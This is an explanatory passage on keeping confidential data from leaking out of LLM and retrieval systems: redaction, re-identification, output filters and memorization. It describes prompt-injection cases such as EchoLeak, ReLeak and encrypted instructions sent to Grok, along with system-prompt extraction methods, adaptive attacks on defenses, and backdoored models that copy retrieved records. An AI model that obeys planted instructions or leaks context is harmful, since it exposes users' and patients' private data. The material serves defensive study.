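A label applies to a whole document, so one confidential sentence can make forty harmless pages unavailable. Redaction removes only the sensitive parts. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes a system in which the operator writes rules in ordinary language, such as "hide patients' names", and a language model applies them to the retrieved text.

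The system follows the principle that a prompt should not contain both unfiltered data and an untrusted person's unfiltered words if that person will see the model's answer. The redacting model therefore sees the documents but not the request, so the user can't tell it to ignore the rules. The answering model then receives the request along with only the redacted documents.

Al Masoud and colleagues compared this with putting the rules and the full documents into one prompt. They used 20 short synthetic articles, two small models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B) and a simple attack that tells the model to ignore its instructions and print what it has received. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer satisfies. Completeness measures how many of the permitted facts the answer contains.

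| Method | Privacy, normal question | Privacy, attack | Completeness, normal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Rephrasing documents first | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Cutting out details first | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

When the rules were in the prompt, the models broke half of them even without an attack. Larger models would probably do better on that test. Removing confidential details from the context first limited the effect of the attack, because a model that prints its whole context can reveal only what is left in it. But 22% of the relevant rules were still broken, and the true share may be higher because the test checks for certain telltale words and would miss a paraphrase.

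Some failures may occur because the system never applies the right rule. To save time, it links each rule to the 50 chunks that resemble it most, and after a search it applies only the highest-ranking linked rules. In a separate test of this step, considering more rules always improved the chance of including the right ones. A hospital with a few strict rules could apply them all. Al Masoud and colleagues also assume that the documents contain no planted instructions, because these could turn off the redactor.

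### Finding people in redacted text

The tests of Presidio showed that ordinary details in combination can identify someone after redaction. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, call such details quasi-identifiers, as opposed to direct identifiers such as names.

A rough calculation shows how quickly quasi-identifiers narrow down whom a record describes. In a town of 100,000 people, about 50,000 are women, and perhaps 1 in 80 of those, or 625, are 46 years old. If 1 in 200 of them lost their jobs in April, about three women remain. Maria Keller's record, with her name removed, also includes a hospital stay for pancreatitis, which probably only one of the three had.

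Charpentier and Lison tested how well software could recover masked passages in biographies, court rulings and synthetic clinical notes. For each passage, a search step looked for related background documents, and a language model then guessed the missing words. This method recovered up to 80% of the masked passages and did better with more background material. In the most favorable condition, that material included the original document, which only someone like a former employee with an old copy would realistically have. But even general background documents contained 51% to 65% of the masked values, depending on the type of text. The figure for court rulings may be too high, because the background included articles that a language model had written about each case.

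Models that can search the web don't need a prepared collection. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of the 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymized form. An earlier attack had linked each of the 53 to a particular person or a small group. The researchers anonymized the interviews further in several ways and had three models try to identify the speakers. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, generally the strongest attacker. Usefulness is the share a reader could still recover of 4,758 pairs of facts, each linking a speaker's background to something they said.

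| Method | People identified (of 53) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier iterative anonymizer | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The other two models identified 26 and 27 people from text processed with Presidio, and two each from text processed with this version of AURA. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

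AURA, a method from Li and colleagues, first uses a model with web search to list the details in a text that could identify the speaker. A second model rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. The software then blanks out every passage that the rewriting changed and generates several sets of replacements. It chooses the set that reveals least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least information. This suits a document that an organization publishes once. Doing it for every retrieved chunk while a user waits would be slow, so an operator would have to prepare the documents in advance.

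The 53 interviews were about 4% of the published set, so these rates don't apply to an average text. The same caution applies to *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), which tested anonymization on 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve attacker setups had identified the person. The interviews came from a set of 822 synthetic ones based on real people who had posted about themselves on Reddit. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters and lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%. Wen and Li report that at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Kimi K3, the best single model, had the same success rate, so the combined figure should be higher unless the others identified nobody that Kimi K3 missed.

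Running Presidio and then paraphrasing lowered average accuracy to 45.9%. A small model trained on records of earlier attacks did better, lowering accuracy to 35.1% by choosing passages to cut that made up 2.64% of the characters. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, though some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. That method would be dangerous in a hospital, where staff might act on the false details.

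### Harmless passages that reveal a secret together

These methods all edit a text but don't account for what its reader already knows. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about police records and must hide the names of people who committed minor offenses. A user asks what offense John Doe committed, and the system answers that a man didn't pay for his parking spot. The answer follows the rule, but a user who knows that the database contains only one John Doe can be fairly sure who the man is, because the question supplied the name that the software removed.

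The missing information can also be in another document. Suppose a hospital's knowledge base contains a ward plan that assigns bed 12 to Maria Keller, and a nursing note that says the patient in bed 12 has pancreatitis from heavy drinking. A classifier that checks each chunk separately could reasonably pass both, because the plan contains no diagnosis and the note contains no name. Anyone who sees both learns her diagnosis.

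Software can look for such combinations by examining the retrieved chunks together, and SD-RAG joins them before redacting partly for this reason. But this works only if one search returns both chunks. A visitor can avoid the check by asking about the ward plan one day and the note the next. Al Masoud and colleagues also hoped that summaries spanning several chunks would reveal combinations that call for redaction. Adding such summaries to the knowledge base raised the privacy score only from 0.74 to 0.75. Using the summaries without the original chunks raised it to 0.81, but completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.53.

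Sensitivity also depends on the reader's role. If the same label or redacted version of Maria Keller's record is used for both her nurse and a visitor, it will either withhold information the nurse needs or reveal confidential information to the visitor. The Copilot rule has the first problem, since it is meant to keep a labeled email out of Copilot's answers even when the person asking wrote the email. Checking each user's permissions before the search avoids much of this conflict, but someone still has to decide which documents a user may see together. For example, a porter may need the ward plan and be allowed to read anonymous nursing notes, but have no right to know whose diagnosis the notes describe, which the two documents together could reveal.

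## Screening retrieved documents for planted instructions

Redaction and sensitivity labels deal with documents that contain secrets. They aren't designed to stop indirect prompt injection, in which the model leaks data because it follows an instruction planted in a document that may contain no secrets itself.

### An innocent request

Suppose Maria Keller's nurse asks the hospital's assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to collect patient details and send them to an outside address. The assistant retrieves this message with the others, and the model may treat the instruction as part of its task. The nurse gets a normal summary and notices nothing wrong.

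As with the radiation question, filtering or rewriting the request can't prevent this, because the harmful text enters the context later, through the search. A permission check wouldn't stop the leak either, since the nurse is allowed to read the records, and a sensitivity label wouldn't keep out the stranger's email, which contains nothing confidential.

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell the contents of an email from the user's own instructions. A model may therefore obey instructions that a stranger planted in the email.

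Willison names three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025). A chatbot that answers from the company's own manuals and can't load links or images lacks the last two, so it isn't exposed. An email assistant often meets all three.

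Criminals have started to plant such instructions. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them, though this doesn't show that any assistant followed the instructions.

### Three ways to screen a document

Screening takes place after the search and before the model reads the results. In the simplest setup, a classifier rates each retrieved passage and the software drops suspicious ones. Developers usually train the classifier on harmless text and known attacks.

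Screening is hard because ordinary email is full of instructions, such as "Please send me the ward plan by Friday." The classifier therefore can't reject every instruction, and has to estimate whether each one is meant for the human recipient or for the assistant. If a planted instruction reads like a request to a colleague, there may be little in its wording to distinguish it from a real one.

An outsider can also send more than one email. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of planted messages, and the attacker sends 100 with different wording. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

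1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice the misses won't be fully independent, and a burst of odd messages might attract attention. Still, a 99% detection rate protects much less against a persistent attacker than it seems to.

Operators can also tag retrieved text and tell the model, in the system prompt, to treat everything between the tags as information and never as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend this in *EchoLeak* for email from outside an organization. It adds almost no overhead, but the model may fail to follow this rule, like any other instruction in the system prompt. Planted text can also imitate messages from the operator. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text to keep the model on its task.

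Cleaning removes parts of a document that a reader wouldn't see or need, such as invisible characters, hidden text, links and embedded images. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless test of hidden text, using an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, solved the sixth question even though they noticed something odd about the document.

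Software that kept only the visible text would have removed the extra question. A classifier would probably have left it in, because an algebra problem contains nothing hostile. However, cleaning doesn't remove visible instructions. It can also miss text in an encoding that the software doesn't recognize, and it removes links that users need.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that they could steal data from Copilot by sending someone an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. It allowed a zero-click attack, meaning the recipient didn't have to open the message or click on anything. The attack took effect when the recipient later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, because Copilot's search then retrieved the email.

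The data at risk included information from the user's earlier chats with Copilot, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral say internal files and messages were also at risk, since Copilot could read whatever the user could. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

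Copilot already had three defenses, but each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited the sites from which Copilot's window could load content. The classifier missed the email because, as SecurityWeek explains, the text seemed to address the human recipient and didn't mention Copilot or AI. The link filter didn't cover every way of writing a link, and the browser rule allowed too much.

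Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found further problems in May. It then corrected the flaw on its own servers and published an advisory on June 11. Microsoft said no customers had been affected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, thought five months was very long for a fix, but said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

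EchoLeak, which the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper describes as a "real-world" exploit, was a demonstration against a real product. Their timeline includes no sign that criminals used it.

Microsoft's entry in GCVE's vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-32711*, puts the flaw in an older category for software that fails to neutralize "special elements" in text. In a database query, for example, certain punctuation can turn data into a command, and a program can neutralize it by following fixed rules. But the instruction in the EchoLeak email was ordinary prose. Reddy and Gujral point out that natural language has no fixed format to check against, so nobody can sanitize it as strictly.

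Microsoft reportedly changed Copilot afterward to strip some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, and added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Leaving those messages out is more dependable than stripping links and images, but then Copilot can't summarize an email from a customer.

Researchers still found ways to attack Copilot after these changes. On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more zero-click attacks, which it named ReLeak. Each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data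 Thief* (2026) reports that the same team had found the earlier flaw, and quotes the team's view that "too little progress has been made."

### Encrypted instructions in Grok

In an August 2026 case involving Grok, xAI's assistant, the planted text was unreadable to a scanner, unlike the EchoLeak email, which Microsoft's classifier could read. Grok can open web pages and run code. A user only had to ask it to summarize a page that an attacker had prepared, and Grok could then send out the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and conversation history, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026).

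Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, had encrypted the instructions on the page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that safety filters typically scan incoming text without decrypting it. Grok's code tool decrypted the instructions after that check, and the model acted on them.

A longer list of suspicious phrases wouldn't help here, since the scanner has no phrases to compare. The operator could instead screen text every time it enters the context, including the output of the assistant's own tools. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that the company's own product stopped the same attack on a coding agent once the decrypted text appeared. This is weak evidence for the product, since Adversa sells it and describes only one such reproduction, but checking tool output is still sensible.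 When encrypted text comes with decryption instructions, the company advises flagging it for review rather than blocking it automatically. Programmers, for example, have legitimate reasons to work with such files.

The case doesn't show how effective Grok's filter was against readable instructions. Adversa AI doesn't establish whether a weaker encoding would also have worked, and it gives no success rate for the attack.

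Adversa says it reported the flaw to xAI on June 3. xAI acknowledged the report but did not say when it would fix the flaw, and it did not answer follow-up messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19. Adversa published its findings the next day but left out the working instructions. Ars Technica also reported on August 20 that Grok was still leaking the data.

Google's Gemini also ran encrypted instructions in Adversa's tests, and they made it produce content that it would normally refuse to write. But the theft of user data didn't carry over. Utevsky told The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026) that Gemini's code tool has no access to outside websites. Here the limit on outgoing connections protected the data even though the model had obeyed the planted text. (Designs that restrict where data can flow build on this idea.)

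### Twelve defenses against an attacker who adapts

Individual cases show that a filter can fail, but not how often. The best evidence on failure rates comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

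In the automated attacks, software proposed hostile texts, scored how close each came to the attack's goal, and used the scores to produce better ones. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table covers the defenses against planted instructions for which the researchers give a simple success rate.

| Defense | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
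|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt to keep the model on the user's task | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers that flag hostile text | above 90% each |
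| PIGuard | Classifier that flags hostile text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2% on the same benchmark. An operator who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

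The twelve also included Data Sentinel, which gives a model a small test task along with the outside text and treats failure as a sign of planted instructions. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case, partly by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it. The last two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, so they are less relevant to leaks.

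The classifiers failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless messages. The detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defenses. Combining several of them didn't stop the attacks either.

These are severe tests, and the percentages don't measure the chance that one hostile email will succeed. The automated attack on the classifiers received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. An attacker who emails a hospital gets no such feedback, but can often practice on the same commercial product first. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot behaved before they found EchoLeak. The benchmarks also include goals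 other than stealing data, such as deleting a file.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the competition's participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A vendor's own automated test can therefore miss attacks that outsiders will find. Because hundreds of people were trying, the result doesn't mean that a typical participant could break every defense.

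Prompt Guard 2 nearly eliminated one of the extraction attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, but that attack was not designed to evade it. The sanitizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which cut attacks through tool data to near zero, was not among the twelve defenses. Its low figure is promising, but several of the broken defenses once had figures just as low.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors useful, because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks. The phishing emails that Barracuda found may be attacks of this kind, if their senders did not write them to evade a particular filter.

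Some of the success rates would probably be lower today, because the tests used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer ones have since replaced. Adversa AI writes that defenses have become much better at stopping plain instructions in a web page, even though it sells protection against them. The success rate of its own attacks on Gemini fell sharply between June and August 2026, but it doesn't publish the figures and can't tell whether Google changed the filters, the model or both.

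## Checking the answer before it is sent

An output filter checks the model's finished answer and can block or edit it. Checks on requests and documents run before the model has written anything, so they have to predict a leak.

Operators add output filters because earlier checks can't detect many leaks. The IKEA attack's questions look ordinary, a harmless question about radiation therapy can bring up a patient's file, and an instruction planted in an email enters the context after the request check has run. An output filter only has to detect confidential text in the answer, however it got there. It can also catch some of what a classifier misses. In *LeakDojo*, adding an output filter roughly halved what the more successful disguised attacks extracted.

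The filter has to cover everything the model can send, including web links and outgoing emails as well as the visible reply.

### Looking for shared words

The simplest output filter compares the answer with the protected text. The operator has that text at hand, because the system prompt is fixed and the software knows which chunks it retrieved for the request. (Filters for training text work similarly but have far more text to compare.)

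A common rule blocks any answer that shares a run of five words with the protected text. If P is the protected text, R is the answer, and G₅ stands for the set of all five-word sequences in a text, the rule is

block R if G₅(P) ∩ G₅(R) ≠ ∅

In words, the filter blocks the answer if the two sets have at least one sequence in common. Here is the rule applied to three possible answers, with Maria Keller's 22-word record as the protected text:

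| Answer | Longest shared run | Shared five-word sequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Keller came to the ward on 3 May with pancreatitis. | 9 words | 5 | blocked |
| Ms. Keller entered hospital in early May because alcohol had inflamed her pancreas. | 1 word | 0 | sent |
| Visitors can come to the ward on 3 May. | 6 words | 2 | blocked |

The filter blocks the copied sentence but lets through the paraphrase, which also reveals the drinking. It also blocks a harmless notice to visitors. Requiring a longer run of matching words would let the notice through, but would make the filter easier to evade by changing a word here and there.

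Some filters instead set a threshold for the share of the protected text that appears in the answer. The record contains 18 five-word sequences. The copied sentence reproduces 28% of them and the notice reproduces 11%, so a cutoff of 20% would separate the two. But if the record were part of a 500-word chunk, the copied sentence would reproduce only 1% of the chunk's sequences. This kind of threshold therefore works poorly for a short secret in a long document.

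Word matching works better for system prompts than for retrieved documents. An assistant rarely has a reason to quote its own instructions, but a RAG system is supposed to use the documents, so a good answer will often repeat a phrase from them.

### Results against plain copying

In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested a filter that blocks an answer if it contains the whole system prompt or shares with it a run of words longer than a set limit. They used attacks meant to extract exact copies of the system prompt. On one collection of prompts, the filter cut the success rate of the strongest attack on Llama-3 from 99% to 0.16%.

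The filter was most useful with models that did not follow instructions. When Das and colleagues told Gemma-2 to keep its system prompt secret but used no filter, the attacks succeeded in 65% to 75% of cases. With the filter, they succeeded in at most 5% of cases on two of the three collections. With GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the instruction alone reduced the success rate of every attack to zero, so a filter could not lower it further in this test.

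The third collection consisted of very short prompts, and attacks on it still had success rates of up to 21% with Gemma-2 and 32% with Llama-3 despite the filter. Das and colleagues don't explain this, but once the model changes a few words, a prompt of one or two sentences may not have a long enough run of unchanged words to reach the filter's limit.

### When the model restates the text

An attacker who knows about the filter can ask for something other than a copy. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested this with the five-word rule in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They first tried to extract system prompts from 11 models without a filter, and counted an attempt as successful if at least 90% of the prompt's words appeared in the right order. On every model, more than half of the attempts succeeded. When the filter replaced any matching answer with an empty one,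 the success rate fell to 0% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna.

The researchers then changed the attack so that the model would disguise the prompt in a form the attacker could convert back. The table shows averages over three collections of prompts.

| Model | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
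| Llama-2 70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The filter nearly stopped extraction from Alpaca, the smallest model, apparently because it couldn't follow the instructions for disguising the text, as the larger models could. Three models from different families are weak evidence for a trend, but one of the winning teams in the SaTML competition noticed the same thing. None of the three models could use one of the two disguises, a simple cipher, but a current model would have little trouble with it. Zhang and colleagues predicted that filters of any kind would become less effective at preventing extraction as models improved.

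Translation had a similar effect on products in public use. Zhang and colleagues obtained what appeared to be Bing Chat's system prompt by having it answer in Japanese. The same request in English failed, probably because Microsoft had a filter for exact copies. The researchers could check their result for Claude 3 Sonnet because a version of its system prompt was public. The extracted text, translated back into English, was close to the public version, apart from three missing sentences and one extra one.

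In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) repeated the five-word test on newer models. They used 59 published types of leak request, first unchanged and then with an added demand to use another language. A separate model judged whether each answer contained a paraphrase of the system prompt, so this test also counted reworded leaks.

| Model | Ordinary requests, no filter | Ordinary requests, filter | Other language, no filter | Other language, filter |
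|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the filter stopped nearly all leaks in the original language but only about a fifth of those in another language. GPT-5-mini restated its instructions in different words even when nobody asked for a translation. Only 2% of the ordinary requests succeeded against GPT-5-mini by a word-overlap score, compared with 42% according to the judge.

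An instruction worked better than the filter here. Jawad and Brunel had a language model write and repeatedly improve a short text to add to the end of the system prompt, keeping the versions that reduced leaks the most. With this text, success rates were between 3% and 9% in both conditions. But the requests in the test were written before the defense, so none was adapted to it.

### Paraphrased documents

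The same weakness appears with retrieved documents. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared copied and paraphrased leaks from a medical RAG system. They gave the model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger word in the request turns on. One version made the model copy the retrieved documents, and the other made it paraphrase them.

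Their filter compared entities, such as names and dates, instead of runs of words. It blocked any answer whose entities overlapped with those in the documents by more than 95%. This is sensible because a paraphrased medical record is of little use without the name and the diagnosis.

| Defense | Copied documents | Paraphrased documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Instruction not to repeat the context | 94.6% | 63.2% |
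| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The instruction made almost no difference, but the filter stopped every copy and about a third of the paraphrases. The filtered system seems to have had the instruction as well, so the fairer comparison is between 94.6% and 63.2%. A paraphrase can get past the filter by leaving out a few entities. Lowering the cutoff would catch more paraphrases, but legitimate answers also repeat names and drugs from the documents. Peng and colleagues give only attack success rates for these defenses, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

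The difference between the two columns is more informative than the percentages themselves, because it shows the filter's effect on a model that readily discloses its documents. The percentages don't show how often an ordinary model would leak, because the model tested, Gemma-2B-IT, had a backdoor. Without the backdoor, three earlier attacks succeeded against it at most 1% of the time. *RAGLeak* (October 2026) also tested backdoored models. A similarity filter completely stopped the older attacks, but none of three detection methods lowered the success rate of an attack with disguised output by more than 10 percentage points.

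### A second model as judge

A language model can detect paraphrases that word matching misses. The operator gives the model the answer, with or without the protected text, and asks whether the answer discloses anything confidential.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a judge that works without the protected text. It checks for one type of personal data at a time and returns a verdict, a confidence score and, if it finds a leak, a message to send instead. The paper tests OpenAI's o4-mini and a Claude Opus model as judges of the reasoning that models write out before answering. Such a judge can find a phone number, but it may not be able to tell a patient's number from the hospital's own.

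Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, gave their judge the protected text. They wanted to protect skills, files of instructions that teach an AI agent a task and that some developers sell. Their filter combines two scores between 0 and 1:

block R if leakage score ≥ 0.60 or word overlap ≥ 0.80

The judge assigns the leakage score, and the overlap score is designed to tolerate small changes in wording and layout. In tests with 12 types of attack, no exact copy got through. The average leakage score fell from 0.91 to 0.05 for plain requests and from 0.81 to 0.39 for the hardest type of attack. The filter raised no false alarms on ordinary answers, but the tests centered on a single skill, so false alarms could be more common elsewhere.

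The drop in the leakage score is partly a result of the test's design. Wang and colleagues used the same judge to filter the answers and to grade the ones that passed, so every answer that passed necessarily scored below 0.60. If the judge fails to detect a certain kind of paraphrase, answers containing it can pass the filter and still be graded as low leakage. Grading with an independent judge or counting the disclosed facts would be a better test.

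Wang and colleagues acknowledge that translated and rewritten skills remain a weakness, which they attribute to thresholds that are too lenient. The detailed results of that test are hard to use because the filter passed answers that its own rule should have blocked. They also stress that repeated attempts take little effort and that an attacker needs only one success to copy a skill.

Using a judge also delays the answer. Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it. A five-word filter can check the text as it is written by holding back the last few words, but a judge that needs the whole answer makes every user wait until the answer is finished and checked.

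### A support assistant that changed format

A recent case seems to support output filters more strongly. The security company Quarkslab tested a client's customer-support assistant in a red-team exercise, in which hired testers play the attackers. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, reports that the assistant refused all direct questions about itself, and the first 129 attempts failed. The testers then switched to asking for its answers in a data format rather than prose, and the second such attempt worked.

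The assistant then disclosed which internal tools it used and what it sent to them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. It never revealed its system prompt. El Yadini explains that the model applies a rule in the system prompt to the question rather than the answer, and calls filtering the output "the only fix that holds".

The studies of paraphrasing support only part of that conclusion. Much of what leaked was technical data that a customer never needs, so the operator could block it by its structure, without comparing any wording. For example, the server could pass on only the text of the final reply. But the support procedures were ordinary prose. If the assistant had paraphrased one for a customer, the reply would have had the right format, and a filter for copied text would probably have let it through.

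The exercise also did not test the proposed fix. To publish the case without exposing the client, El Yadini used GPT-4.1-mini to build a replica for an invented health insurer. The replica's server sent users whatever the model wrote, so the exercise shows the danger of having no output filter, but not how well a filter would withstand an attacker who expected one.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested something close to the structural fix. They had a model write its reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer in separate sections, and a script showed the attacker only the final answer. With this setup, an existing attack recovered less of the system prompt.

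Researchers built a new attack for systems that show users little of their output and tested it on six agents that operate phones, web browsers or computers. It recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms in the agents' system prompts, so hiding the agents' intermediate steps did not reliably protect the prompts.

In a separate test on a chatbot, Li and colleagues added a simple instruction not to reveal the system prompt. The new attack then recovered 15% of key terms, down from 50%. Three of the five older attacks also recovered fewer terms, while the two weakest recovered slightly more. Li and colleagues had expected the drop because none of the attacks was designed to get around a defense.

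### Answers that contain no trace of the secret

Output filters scan for confidential text or its meaning, but an answer can reveal something about a secret without containing either. A secret in the context slightly changes the model's word probabilities, even when the model is writing about something else.

In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026), researchers put a four-digit PIN in the context of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and had it produce unrelated lists of numbers. They removed any output that came close to the PIN, as a filter for near copies would. They could still identify the exact PIN from about 20 of the remaining outputs in 48% of cases, compared with 0.01% for a random guess.

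This method requires the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, which users of a commercial assistant can't normally see in full. The researchers tested it only on PINs and numerical tasks. They recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records out of any context used to answer outsiders.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in commercial models. Even when a model refused to reveal a secret, its harmless answers carried some information about the secret. The researchers trained an attacking model to exploit this, and it extracted complete social security numbers from realistic agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that training models to refuse and filtering their answers are not enough, and that protecting such secrets may require mathematical guarantees about how the model generates text.

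## Data the model learned in training

If a model learned confidential text in training, it can reproduce that text even when the context contains no documents. To catch this, an output filter would have to compare the answer with all the training data instead of a few retrieved chunks.

### How a model memorizes text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, but for some passages the probabilities rise so far that the model can continue them word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) similarly defines memorization as encoding particular training sequences in the weights so that the model gives them very high probability.

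The usual test splits 100 tokens of training text in half. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50, which are about 38 words. If the model gives each correct token a probability of p, it will reproduce all 50 with a probability of p⁵⁰:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%, 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹⁵

A model that only writes fluently will therefore almost never produce the exact wording by chance. But a match doesn't prove memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that capable models also reproduce text from outside their training data, for example by copying it from the prompt. The paper uses comparable text from outside the training data to set a probability threshold, and counts a passage as extracted only if its probability is above the threshold.

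Earlier work found that memorization increases with the size of the model and with the number of times a text occurs in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, a large study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), shows the effect of size clearly. The researchers had each model generate a billion tokens and counted the distinct 50-token sequences that also occurred in its training data. The training data for LLaMA and Falcon was not public, so they searched nine terabytes of web text instead, and those counts are probably too low.

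| Model family | Smaller version | Sequences found | Larger version | Sequences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 3 billion parameters | 1.60 million | 7 billion | 2.90 million |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.81 million | 6.9 billion | 1.28 million |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.37 million | 6 billion | 0.59 million |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 0.63 million | 65 billion | 2.93 million |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 0.10 million | 40 billion | 0.20 million |

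Longer training can also increase leakage. Developers often train a fairly small model on far more text than its size would call for, because a small model is cheaper to run. Good text is limited, so they may train on the same data several times, and Nasr and colleagues found that this repetition made more of the data extractable.

A patient's record may not be safe even if it occurs only once in the training data. Her name and diagnosis can recur in every letter about her, and a hospital that trains a model on a small collection may well go over the collection several times.

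### Why document filters can't reach it

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patient letters, meaning that it continues training an existing model on them. Later the hospital labels Maria Keller's record as confidential and removes it from the knowledge base. The search can no longer return the record, but the model's weights have not changed, so the model may still be able to reproduce parts of it.

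Memorized text is hard to remove by editing the weights. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* concludes that a model's ability to recite training text is intertwined with its general abilities, which makes it hard to control. The amount of memorized text can also be large. Nasr and colleagues extracted nearly a gigabyte of training text from the largest GPT-Neo model and estimated that memorized text takes up about 10% of its capacity.

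### A filter for the whole training set

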